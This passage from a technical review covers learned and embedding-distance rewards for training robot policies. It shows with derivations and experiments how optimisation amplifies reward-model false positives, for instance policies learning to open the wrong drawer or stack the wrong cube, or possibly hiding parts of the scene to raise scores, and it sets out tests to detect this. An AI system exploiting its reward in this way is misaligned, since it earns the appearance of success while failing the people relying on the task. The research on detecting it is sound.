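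O'Mahoney and Havoutis acknowledge that the distance ignores force, contact stability, language and the robot's joint state. A robot that carefully picks up the wrong fruit can therefore stay close to the training images throughout. They also note that the policy could collect more reward by lingering in familiar scenes, and that the reward may penalize a new but successful recovery. The penalty for failure is meant to prevent lingering, but they did not test the method without it. They trained for only one round on fixed recordings, so the policy was never trained further on its own attempts to raise the reward.

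### When the policy supplies its own measure

DistAL already borrows the policy's encoder. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to let that encoder decide whether an attempt succeeded. Their reference points are the last frames of successful demonstrations, and every embedding is scaled to length 1. If D is the average squared distance from an attempt's final image to its k nearest reference points, the score is

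exp(−D/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the score falls. With τ = 0.1, a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the reference points gives D = 0.02 and a score of 0.82, and a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.37. The robot receives this score only at the end. To keep a cube that merely passes over the container from counting, the reward can use the lowest score over the last few frames.

Schaffer and colleagues have not yet trained a robot with this reward. So far they have only a starting policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that learned by imitating 245 demonstrations of putting a small green cube into a container. It succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. The most common error, which caused 8 of the 22 failures, was not centring the gripper over the cube. They plan to leave the VLA unchanged and train a second, smaller policy that makes limited corrections to its movements.

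They aim to accept at least 90% of real successes and at most 2% of failures. For a policy that succeeds 56% of the time, about 98% of the accepted attempts would then be real successes. For one that succeeds 5% of the time, 100 attempts would yield 4.5 true acceptances and 1.9 false ones, so about 30% of the accepted attempts would be failures. Training can also raise the 2% false acceptance rate, because it favours whichever failures the encoder accepts. The plan therefore has people label videos without seeing the scores, and their labels are never used in the reward.

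Sharing an encoder between the policy and the reward can hide errors. If the embedding barely changes when the cube lies beside the container instead of in it, the policy may fail to detect a bad placement and the reward may still be high. A separate encoder might miss the same difference, but it might also make different errors. Freezing the encoder keeps scores comparable over time, so the same photograph earns the same reward in the first week of practice and the last, but it does not fix these shared errors.

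In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained robots with a reward computed from a frozen copy of the policy. The copy predicts the number of steps left to the goal, and the reward follows the change rule with this prediction in place of an embedding distance. An attempt counts as a success when the prediction falls to nearly zero. On LanguageTable, a tabletop manipulation setup, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

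With discounting, part of that reward is higher in states from which the demonstrators usually finished quickly. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy near situations that the demonstrators handled well. The same argument would apply to a distance that matched the demonstrators' remaining time, but both versions assume that the measure is accurate in unfamiliar states.

*PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) updates its distance measure as the policy changes. It trains a small network to turn the VLA's last-layer features into an embedding of 32 numbers, whose straight-line distance to the goal should match the number of remaining action chunks (short sequences of actions executed together). Training this network does not alter the VLA, but the VLA's features shift as the policy improves, so the network keeps training on new attempts. Some such network seems necessary,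 because when O'Mahoney and Havoutis measured distances between image features taken after the VLA's language model, the distances had an AUROC of 0.31 on LIBERO, worse than guessing.

For each chunk, the advantage is

d(o, g) − d(o′, g) − 1

A chunk that brings the robot exactly one chunk closer scores 0, and one that achieves nothing scores −1, so the robot gains nothing by hovering. For failed attempts, g is a running average of the task's successful final embeddings. If successes are rare while the features shift, this average could become outdated.

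On LIBERO, adding this advantage to GRPO's raised average success from 97.1% to 99.1%, with three training runs each. The distance-based advantage alone reached 97.7%, but the method still needed success labels to choose its goals. On four harder two-armed tasks in simulation, the average rose from 79% to 92%. Replacing the straight-line distance with a general network that outputs a single number lowered the LIBERO average to 96.7%, although that comparison used one run.

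On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 75% to 95% at folding clothes and from 70% to 95% at stacking plates, over 20 trials each. A competing method reached 90% on both, a difference of one trial per task. People could take over during practice, and their corrections became training data. In one plotted rollout, the value dropped sharply when a block slipped from the gripper and rose again after the robot recovered it, so the measure did not just follow elapsed time. The ablations vary the loss and the form of the value, so they do not show whether retraining the measure works better than freezing it.

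### Comparing the reference points

| Method | Distance runs to | Success labels for new attempts | Encoder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORA-1.5 | A goal image or a nearby demonstration frame | None | Separate video model | Simulation and real arm |
| SRPO | Successful attempts from the same batch | Needed | Separate video model, frozen | Practice in simulation, recorded data on a real arm |
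| DistAL | The VLA's training images | Needed | Copy of the policy's, frozen | Simulation and two real tasks |
| Intrinsic Robot Rewarding | Final frames of successful demonstrations | Only for checking | Copy of the policy's, frozen | None yet for the reward |
| PF-RL | Final frames of successful attempts | Needed | The policy's own, which keeps changing | Simulation and four real tasks |

Success labels limit the harm a wrong distance can do. In SRPO, a failed attempt with a perfect distance score still earns less than any success, and in DistAL it still incurs the final penalty. TimeRewarder's success bonus had a similar role. Intrinsic Robot Rewarding has no such limit during training, so it depends most on its distance being right.

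The methods also differ in how far they take the policy from its data. NORA-1.5 only re-ranks the policy's own actions in recorded scenes. DistAL learns from one fixed set of rollouts, favours familiar images, and trains only the part of the VLA that generates actions. Schaffer and colleagues plan limited corrections that would restrict each movement, though many small corrections can still lead to an unfamiliar scene. SRPO goes furthest, because after practice its policy moved the gripper through regions that a policy trained on all the demonstrations never visited, and grasped objects in new ways.

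SRPO could tolerate this because a simulator labelled every attempt correctly. Robots in factories and homes often have no such source of labels. Among these methods, only Ghasemipour and colleagues' has let a learned measure decide success while real robots practised, and a person still supervised the robots and could end an attempt.

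## How policy improvement exploits errors in the distance

An embedding distance contains errors before any robot trains on it, and policy improvement makes the errors that raise the score more common.

Most direct measurements of this effect come from reward models that score a video against an instruction, not from distances to a goal image. Errors spread for the same reason in both cases, which depends only on the scores and not on how a model computes them. Which failures score well may differ.

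### Errors present before any training

Changing the camera position or the lighting changes the image but not the task. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the camera or the lighting in expert videos and recorded how much several learned rewards changed, none of which is a distance to a goal. VIPER scores how likely a video is under a video-prediction model, Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video generator, and ReWiND estimates progress. Their own reward, DiTaR, uses an encoder trained to filter out visual changes unrelated to the task.

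| Change to the video | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | ReWiND | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved, simulation | 44.6% | 42.8% | 59.5% | 24.3% |
| Camera turned by 8°, simulation | 40.9% | 44.7% | 55.0% | 28.3% |
| Strong lighting change, simulation | 49.7% | 39.3% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| Camera moved, real videos | 10.2% | 32.3% | 60.8% | 4.2% |
| Camera turned by 8°, real videos | 16.1% | 34.7% | 30.0% | 4.3% |
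| Strong lighting change, real videos | 29.5% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 1.6% |

Shuffling neighbouring frames, which scrambles the movement, changed the average reward in simulation by only 0.6% for Diffusion Reward and 0.1% for ReWiND. Both rewards responded far more to the camera than to the local order of frames.

If a new camera position adds the same amount to the reward of every image, the ranking of rollouts stays the same, so even a large shift doesn't mislead the robot. A robot can exploit a shift that it controls. It can't move a camera bolted to the table, but it can move one on its wrist, cast a shadow or put its arm in front of the lens. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyviewMeter* that occlusion, like viewpoint, can change the output of robotic reward models even when the state of the task hasn't changed. If hiding part of the scene raises the score, the robot can learn to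 hide it.

Embeddings have the same weakness. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to embed images of five simulated tasks, each seen from three viewpoints. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. Such maps distort distances, so this one shows which images are neighbours but not how far apart the groups are. When compared with the five task instructions, each image also had only a weak tendency to be most similar to the instruction for its own task.

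Small physical changes can also disappear in the embedding. Zhou and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward during a successful button press, and it fluctuated and often fell as the arm approached the goal. They conclude that the model is insensitive to fine physical detail. One plotted rollout is weak evidence, but VIP also scored the mimed window opening as progress, which supports the same conclusion because the missing contact with the handle changes very little of the image.

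Several encoders in earlier sections gave too much weight to the arm's pose, but not every embedding does. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) measured how far LeWorldModel's embedding moves when one thing in the Push-T scene moves. Moving the block shifted the embedding much more than moving the agent that pushes it, though the effect levelled off after about 16 to 32 pixels. The earlier encoders may differ because a real arm often covers more of the image than the object does, whereas the pusher in Push-T is a small disc.

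A reward can also fail to reflect which object the task is about. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Robometer, a reward model that outputs a probability of success, rather than a distance, from eight frames of a rollout and an instruction. Robometer scored 3,584 simulated rollouts of a robot at a chest of drawers, then scored them again with only the instruction changed. The table shows the mean scores.

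| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer detects that the robot opened a drawer, but doesn't score the top drawer higher when the instruction includes the word "top". Another reward model, RoboReward-8B, has the same problem. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it scored rollouts that opened the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 and those that opened the top drawer 4.83. A goal image would show the correct drawer open, so an embedding distance would make this error only if the encoder gave the two scenes similar embeddings.

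The usual plot of distance along a demonstration may not reveal any of these errors. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that the distance can fall along a demonstration even though a planner that uses it doesn't rank the expert's next actions above random ones. Prediction errors may contribute, because the planner scores predicted embeddings. However, planning for distant goals also failed when the planner used exact dynamics instead of predictions.

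### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones, and that cosine similarity produces many overly high ones. They worked with three games, not robots, and used CLIP to compare an agent's recent play with an instruction.

Researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on clips of play paired with matching instructions, then altered some pairs so that they no longer matched. They reversed the frames, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two subtasks or removed one. The altered pairs still received high similarity scores, even though the training had included similar pairs as negative examples. An agent could therefore earn much of the reward for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" by only picking up the tool.

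Their theory treats the learned reward as an estimate h(s) of the future reward available from state s. The true value under the best policy is V*(s). The agent trains on a mixture of the real reward and h, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 that is larger the less it relies on h. An earlier theorem bounds the loss in performance that comes from training on this mixture:

loss ≤ (1 − λ)γ · (B₁ + B₂)

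B₁ = average over the best policy's rollouts of Σ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹ [V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)]

B₂ = average over the agent's own rollouts of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ [h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ)]

Here Ṽ* is the best achievable value under the mixed reward. Values of h that are too low increase B₁ only if they occur in states on the best policy's route, which doesn't change during training. Values that are too high increase B₂ if they occur in states the agent visits. Training draws the agent towards states where h is high, so these overestimates can increase B₂ further as training continues.

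B₂ can't be positive if h is pessimistic, meaning that in every state some action has an immediate reward plus discounted next value of h that is at least h(s). Huang and colleagues show that one overestimate can break this condition. Suppose h is no higher than V* in every state that can follow s, but h(s) > V*(s). Then the best action from s gives at most

max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)] ≤ V*(s) < h(s)

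The proof compares upper bounds, so it doesn't show that false positives cause a larger loss in every case. Setting h to zero everywhere satisfies the condition when rewards are never negative, but gives the agent no guidance.

The experiments test this more directly. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers built artificial reward models from the agent's true position, which let them add one kind of error at a time. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and some also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

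| Reward in addition to the game's own | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct subgoal rewards | 100% |
| Curiosity bonus | 100% |
| Curiosity bonus and correct subgoal rewards | 100% |
| Curiosity bonus, with small rewards near each subgoal as well | 73.3% |
| Curiosity bonus, with subgoals rewarded in any order | 16.7% |

When the agent was rewarded for subgoals in any order, it kept walking towards the exit without the key that opens it. Huang and colleagues treat training with only the curiosity bonus as the case where every subgoal reward is missing, and conclude that missing rewards do less harm than false ones. That conclusion depends on the bonus, because without it, removing the subgoal rewards lowered success from 100% to 0%. Missing rewards can therefore make the agent fail completely when it has no other way to find the goal. A pretrained robot policy that already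 succeeds sometimes should tolerate some missing rewards.

Agents also did poorly when the reward model was highly accurate on held-out data. In Crafter, a survival game, one fine-tuned model had a precision of 98%, so only 2% of the examples it accepted were wrong. Yet the agent trained with its reward scored 9.4, compared with 16.8 for an agent trained without it. False positives may not explain the whole gap, because Huang and colleagues also found that their fixed list of instructions was poorly suited to this game.

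Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that a policy learned to exploit false positives in a simulated nut-assembly task. The reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of success, again not a distance. The model sometimes classified an attempt as successful when the robot had only picked up the nut. Across five training runs, the policy collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

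### Why searching harder finds larger errors

The plan with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. If a planner compares equally good plans, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 32 scores will be about 2.1 too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2 too high. Comparing more plans therefore raises the highest score without finding a better plan.

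If the plans also differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, about half of the winner's lead is real. A larger search then still helps, but it improves true quality only about half as much as it improves the score. The true result gets worse only if the errors are larger where the search leads. This seems to have happened to several encoders that Ma and colleagues compared with VIP, since a larger search often lowered their success rates. The TwoRoom distance that Singh measured has such larger errors far from the goal, where moving farther away lowers the planner's cost.

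Training a policy can compound these errors, because each updated policy gathers the next batch of rollouts.

### How the share of each outcome changes

Many training methods discourage the policy from moving too far from its starting point. In this case there is an exact formula for the best policy under a given reward. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of rollout τ under the initial policy, and r(τ) its total reward. Training maximises

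E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over rollouts from the new policy π. The penalty weight β is large when optimisation is weak and small when it is strong. The solution takes four steps:

1. Define π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solve this for the reward: r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
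4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*.

Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β) and rescales. The derivation doesn't require the reward to be correct, so r can be an embedding distance.

The share of rollouts with a particular outcome c changes in proportion to the average of exp(r/β) within that outcome. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

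p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

where r̄_c is the mean reward of outcome c and r̄ the mean over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. A failure doesn't have to outscore success to grow. It only has to outscore the average rollout, and if the initial policy usually fails badly, that average is low.

In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, a robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. In a wrong-object failure, it fails to do this and instead opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, by more than another 20 mm. Over 512 rollouts of the initial policy, which had learned only from demonstrations, Robometer's mean score was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

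| Outcome | Share before training | Mean reward | Reward minus overall mean | Share at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 58% |

The last column treats the reward as constant within each outcome. For success, 0.172 × exp(0.64) = 0.326. The same calculation gives 0.260 for the wrong drawer and 0.822 for other failures. Dividing each by their sum, 1.408, gives the new shares. Although Robometer scores success slightly higher than the wrong drawer, the shares of both rise, because rollouts in which the robot achieves little now make up a smaller share.

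### Training results for the wrong drawer

The policy was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO, using 40 rounds of 126 rollouts in each run, and tested each resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions as the initial policy. In the control runs, the reward was the true fraction of the required opening, which the simulator provides exactly. The table shows changes in percentage points.

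| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer as the reward produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training with true completion, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 13.0. Every Robometer run showed the increase, as did three more runs with new random seeds. The final policies had moved about equally far from the initial one under both rewards, so the difference comes from the reward, not the amount of training.

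The published recipe rewards predicted progress and ends the rollout when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. This test offers little protection. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes.

The formula also matches the measurements reasonably well. Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 initial rollouts, choosing β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures; the measured rises averaged 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs. With true completion as the reward, the predicted changes were +14.3 in success and −2.5 in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured changes were +14.5 and +1.9. The formula may have underestimated the failures because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting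 only changes how often existing behaviour occurs.

The researchers compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after five Robometer runs, using a second starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Among failures that did not involve the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Robometer mostly turned ineffective movements into effective ones, some of which were at the wrong drawer.

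Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, to see whether the problem exists outside the simulator. Each row below covers 120 trials, and each of the two trained rows combines three training runs with 40 trials per run.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
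| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training nearly tripled the wrong-drawer rate. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a wide 95% interval (4.2 to 25.0) that excludes zero. The difference in success is too small to distinguish from chance. The learned behaviour transferred to a real arm, but the trials did not test training on the arm itself with Robometer's score.

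The comparison with the overall mean assumes that a failure can replace any other rollout. That assumption did not hold in a task where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The effect of training therefore depended on which of these two outcomes scored higher, and Robometer favoured stacks from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a similar-looking decoy in the favoured position, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. After the researchers swapped the two cubes, training with the same reward eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised task success to 88%.

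### When success starts to fall

As training removes low-scoring failures, the mean score rises, so an outcome that was above the mean at first may end up below it. Under strong optimisation, the outcome with the highest scores comes to dominate, and its initial share matters less and less.

The two drawer policies show how much this depends on small differences in score. For the policy trained only on demonstrations, success scores 0.64 on average and the wrong drawer scores 0.61. For the policy with earlier reward training, success averages 0.63 and the wrong drawer 0.70, and the overall mean is 0.34. The shares below come from applying the formula to both policies, again with a constant reward for each outcome.

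| Penalty weight β | Demonstrations only: success | Demonstrations only: wrong drawer | Earlier reward training: success | Earlier reward training: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 96% |

At β = 1, the two policies change similarly. At β = 0.02, one nearly always opens the right drawer and the other nearly always opens the wrong one. These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because scores vary within each outcome and strong optimisation depends on the highest ones. In the rollouts that Luo and colleagues collected while studying the policy with earlier reward training, wrong-drawer failures received 13 of the 16 highest Robometer scores.

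They reached this stage with more restricted training. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed sets of random numbers from which the policy generates its actions. With so few options, training can quickly concentrate on the one that scores highest. In two drawer runs with GRPO and Robometer's score, successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107, while Robometer's mean score rose from about 0.33 to 0.79. Training the selector on true completion gave 112 successes, so the 24 options were enough to solve the task.

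Another experiment used the same restricted training with an actual embedding similarity as the reward, LIV's cosine similarity between the final image and the instruction. The task was stacking with a blue decoy. The table combines results from four training runs, each tested 64 times.

| Selector | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 | −0.170 |
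| Trained on LIV | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 | −0.163 |
| Trained on true success | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 | −0.177 |

The similarity fell as the robot learned the task, and training the robot to raise it made the robot stack the wrong cube. The cosines differ by only about 0.01, but the training algorithms rescaled the rewards within each batch or group, so a tiny difference can affect the policy as strongly as a large one.

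The result doesn't hold for every scene. When Luo and colleagues tested the same four selectors with a nearly red decoy, wrong-object stacks didn't clearly increase with any of them. LIV also didn't increase wrong-drawer failures in six drawer runs. The robot didn't learn to open the correct drawer in those runs either. The similarity rose in five of the six, but combined successes fell by 6 out of 384. LIV compares an image with a sentence, so none of these runs tests a distance to a goal image.

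### Why a low average error is not enough

The 98% precision in Crafter and Robometer's mean scores were both measured on fixed sets of examples. As Luo and colleagues note, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy.

A short derivation shows how the guarantee depends on the data. Let D(τ) be the share of rollout τ in the data, r its true reward and r̂ its predicted reward. The average error is

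ε = Σ D(τ) · |r̂(τ) − r(τ)|

Suppose τ* is truly the best rollout, but training finds a different rollout τ′ with the highest predicted reward. The regret is r(τ*) − r(τ′). Since r̂(τ*) is no higher than r̂(τ′), the regret can't exceed the sum of the two prediction errors. Each of these errors counts towards ε in proportion to its share of the data, so

regret ≤ ε / min(D(τ*), D(τ′))

A low error therefore guarantees a good result only if it is low compared with the share of the rarer rollout. For any fixed error above zero, the guarantee becomes useless when that share is small enough.

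For example, suppose half of the data are successes that the model scores at 0.99 instead of 1. One rollout in a thousand is a failure that it scores at 1 instead of 0, and it scores everything else correctly. The average error is only 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.006, but the failure has the highest score, so a policy that maximises the predicted reward always fails, and its regret is 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with data like these, the average error would have to be below 0.0001.

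A penalty for moving away from the initial policy helps in this example if the policy starts with the same mix of rollouts. Successes are then 500 times as common as the false positive before training, and 500 × exp(−0.01/β) times as common afterwards, where β is the weight of the penalty. The false positive becomes more common than success only when β is below about 0.0016. But if successes also start at one in a thousand, the false positive ends up more common at every value of β, because the penalty is the same for two equally rare rollouts and the false positive has the higher reward.

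For an embedding distance, the relevant data are the images used to train the encoder. VIP's encoder was trained on videos of people and none of the robot's own rollouts, so the bound gives no guarantee for those rollouts, however well the distances fit the videos. VIP's results on real tasks suggest that the distance may still be accurate on the robot, but that accuracy depends on how well the encoder generalises.

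## Testing the reward before and during training

A researcher can test directly whether an embedding distance is accurate on the robot's own rollouts. The six steps below start with the test that takes the least effort. Most of the published results again come from reward models that are not distances to a goal image, but the tests use only the reward scores, so they also work for embedding distances.

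### 1. Plot the distance along successful videos

One way to test the reward is to plot the distance from each frame to the goal image in several successful videos that were not used to train the encoder, and count the steps on which the distance rises. The goal image should come from a different video. If it is the last frame of the same video, the lighting, background and final arm pose match exactly, which makes the distance seem to work better than it will in use.

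Some tasks require the robot to back away from the object, so a rise in the distance is not always an error. Filming a motionless scene helps to distinguish these rises from errors, because any change in the distance in that footage is noise.

Fei and colleagues reported a count of this kind for a benchmark of 700 successful and 300 failed trajectories. On five real-robot tasks, for each of which they give the same numbers of trajectories, the progress computed from SRPO's embedding distance rose on 97.8% of steps. But they had picked the successes by hand for steady progress, leaving out any in which the robot dropped an object and had to retrieve it. They also rescaled the distances in each successful video so that the largest became 0 and the smallest became 1. A distance that shrinks from 10 to 9.9 then gives the same curve as one that shrinks from 10 to 0, so it is better to plot the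 raw distances on a shared axis.

The rescaling also creates some of the benchmark's separation between successes and failures. A success gets a 1 at its own closest point, however far away that is, while a failure gets a 1 only at zero distance from a group of successes. The reported gap of 169.5 standard deviations is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other measure of separation, which was 0.570, when complete separation would give 0.693.

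### 2. Compute the value-order correlation

VOC, the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, summarizes the plot in one number. But in a successful video, anything that changes steadily correlates with time. An encoder that recorded only the arm's pose could reach a VOC near 1 on videos of an arm closing a drawer. It would produce the same curve for a failure in which the arm made the same movement without touching the drawer. Adding failed videos to the calculation doesn't solve this, because correct scores for a failed attempt shouldn't keep rising. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore computes VOC only on clean successes and uses separate measures for failures and retries.

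*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a high VOC can hide. (This is not the Liu who led the work on TimeRewarder.) The benchmark covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots. The table shows some of the results for models not trained on those tasks.

| Model | VOC | VOC, forward then backward | VOC, recurring scenes | Success scored above failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
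| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 90% |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 60% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 81% |
| LIV | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 54% |

The forward-then-backward test plays a successful video to the end and then in reverse, as one sequence. The scores should rise and then fall. A score that only increases with time gets +1 for the forward half and −1 for the reversed half, which averages to 0. TOPReward, which uses the probability a vision-language model assigns to the video matching the instruction, does poorly on this test despite its high VOC.

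LIV's two scores are identical because it scores each image separately, so an image gets the same score in either direction. The same is true of any distance between two single images, so the backward test adds no information about such a reward. Recurring scenes are the harder test, because the same image can appear at different stages of a task. LIV is the only embedding similarity in the table, and it scored close to chance throughout, but it compared the images with a sentence rather than a goal image.

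If the reward declares success at a threshold, successful videos can also be used to test that threshold. Gumbsch and colleagues made a clip ending at each frame of every demonstration, so one video yielded many unfinished clips and a few finished ones. They measured how often a vision-language model correctly rejected the unfinished clips and accepted the finished ones. Both rates matter, because a reward that never reports success rejects every unfinished clip. This test can find a threshold that triggers too early, such as when the robot has only picked the object up, but it can't find a failure that looks unlike any part of a demonstration.

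### 3. Rank pairs of poor and random rollouts

The next test uses pairs of rollouts in which at least one is poor, and measures how often the better one gets the higher score. In Roy and colleagues' version, which compares single moments, the best model reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, none of them an embedding distance, with people's judgments of real-robot rollouts. For picking up and placing objects, the models' judgments matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. For tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%. In one video, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while pouring, and scores from two of the models kept rising during the spill. Each rollout's score was the sum of its rewards over all steps, so differences in length may explain some of the disagreement. It is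 safest to combine rewards the same way in the test as in training.

The result depends largely on which pairs are compared. Almost any reward can distinguish expert behavior from random movement, so a useful set needs to pair attempts of similar quality, including some that nearly succeed.

If the goal is given as a sentence, rewording it without changing its meaning should also leave a video's score unchanged. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* on 2,390 real-robot trajectories with 21,673 rewordings. Models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how often the same trajectory got both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5). The figures below are for rewordings that turn a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

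| Model | Trajectories with contradictory scores | Average true score of its choice from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7% | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0% | 3.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 3.98 |
| RoboReward-8B | 11.4% | 3.96 |
| RoboReward-4B | 8.6% | 3.89 |

The last column shows the results when each model chose the trajectory it scored highest out of 20. A random choice would average 3.16 and a perfect one 4.56. The three general-purpose models had almost the same average error, so that error did not predict that Gemini's choices would be barely better than random. The RoboReward models may have had an advantage, because the trajectories come from a benchmark by the same group. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more stable.

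A model can also be too insensitive to the instruction. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 wrote a program that rewarded the difference in pixels between consecutive frames, so any movement counted as progress. Pairing a video with the opposite instruction is a quick test for this problem.

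When the reward uses a goal image, the equivalent first test is to replace that image with another picture of the same finished task and check that the ranking hardly changes. The second is to use a picture of a different outcome, which should change the ranking.

### 4. Score each type of failure separately

*Robometer* (2026) describes three types of failure. After an irreversible failure, such as a spill, the score should drop sharply. If the robot makes too little progress, the score should level off or fluctuate. In a semantic failure, the robot moves competently but doesn't follow the instruction, and the score should stay low throughout. The wrong-object failures in the previous section are semantic failures, and Robometer itself gave many of them high scores.

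Tests need a separate category for mistakes that the robot tries to correct. RoboValue includes matched rollouts in which the robot makes a mistake and then ignores it, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. The score should fall at the mistake, rise during an attempt to fix it, and then keep rising if the attempt succeeds or fall again if it fails. The best model followed this whole pattern in 39% of cases, compared with about 17% for random rises and falls.

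An average over all failures can hide a type of failure that the reward scores wrongly. The usual summary, the AUROC, is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success scores higher. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.1, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Luo and colleagues calculated it for Robometer on the drawer task. The initial policy's 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. Each success therefore belongs to 72 pairs with a wrong-drawer failure and 352 with another failure, and the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups weighted by size:

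AUROC = (72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC looks good even though Robometer was close to guessing on wrong-drawer failures, because these make up only 17% of all failures. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The AUROC of 0.539 on wrong-drawer failures has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.63, all of it far below 0.914.

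The masking was worse in the rollouts from the study that began with earlier reward training. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but it was only 0.372 for wrong-drawer failures, so Robometer ranked them above successes more often than not. For the other failures it was 0.959.

### 5. Check the initial policy's rollouts

A separate AUROC for each type still doesn't predict what training will do, because a failure only has to outscore the rollouts it can replace, not success, to become more common. Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check to run before training:

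1. Run the initial policy once on the starting conditions of the final test.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that training will use.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they can replace. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

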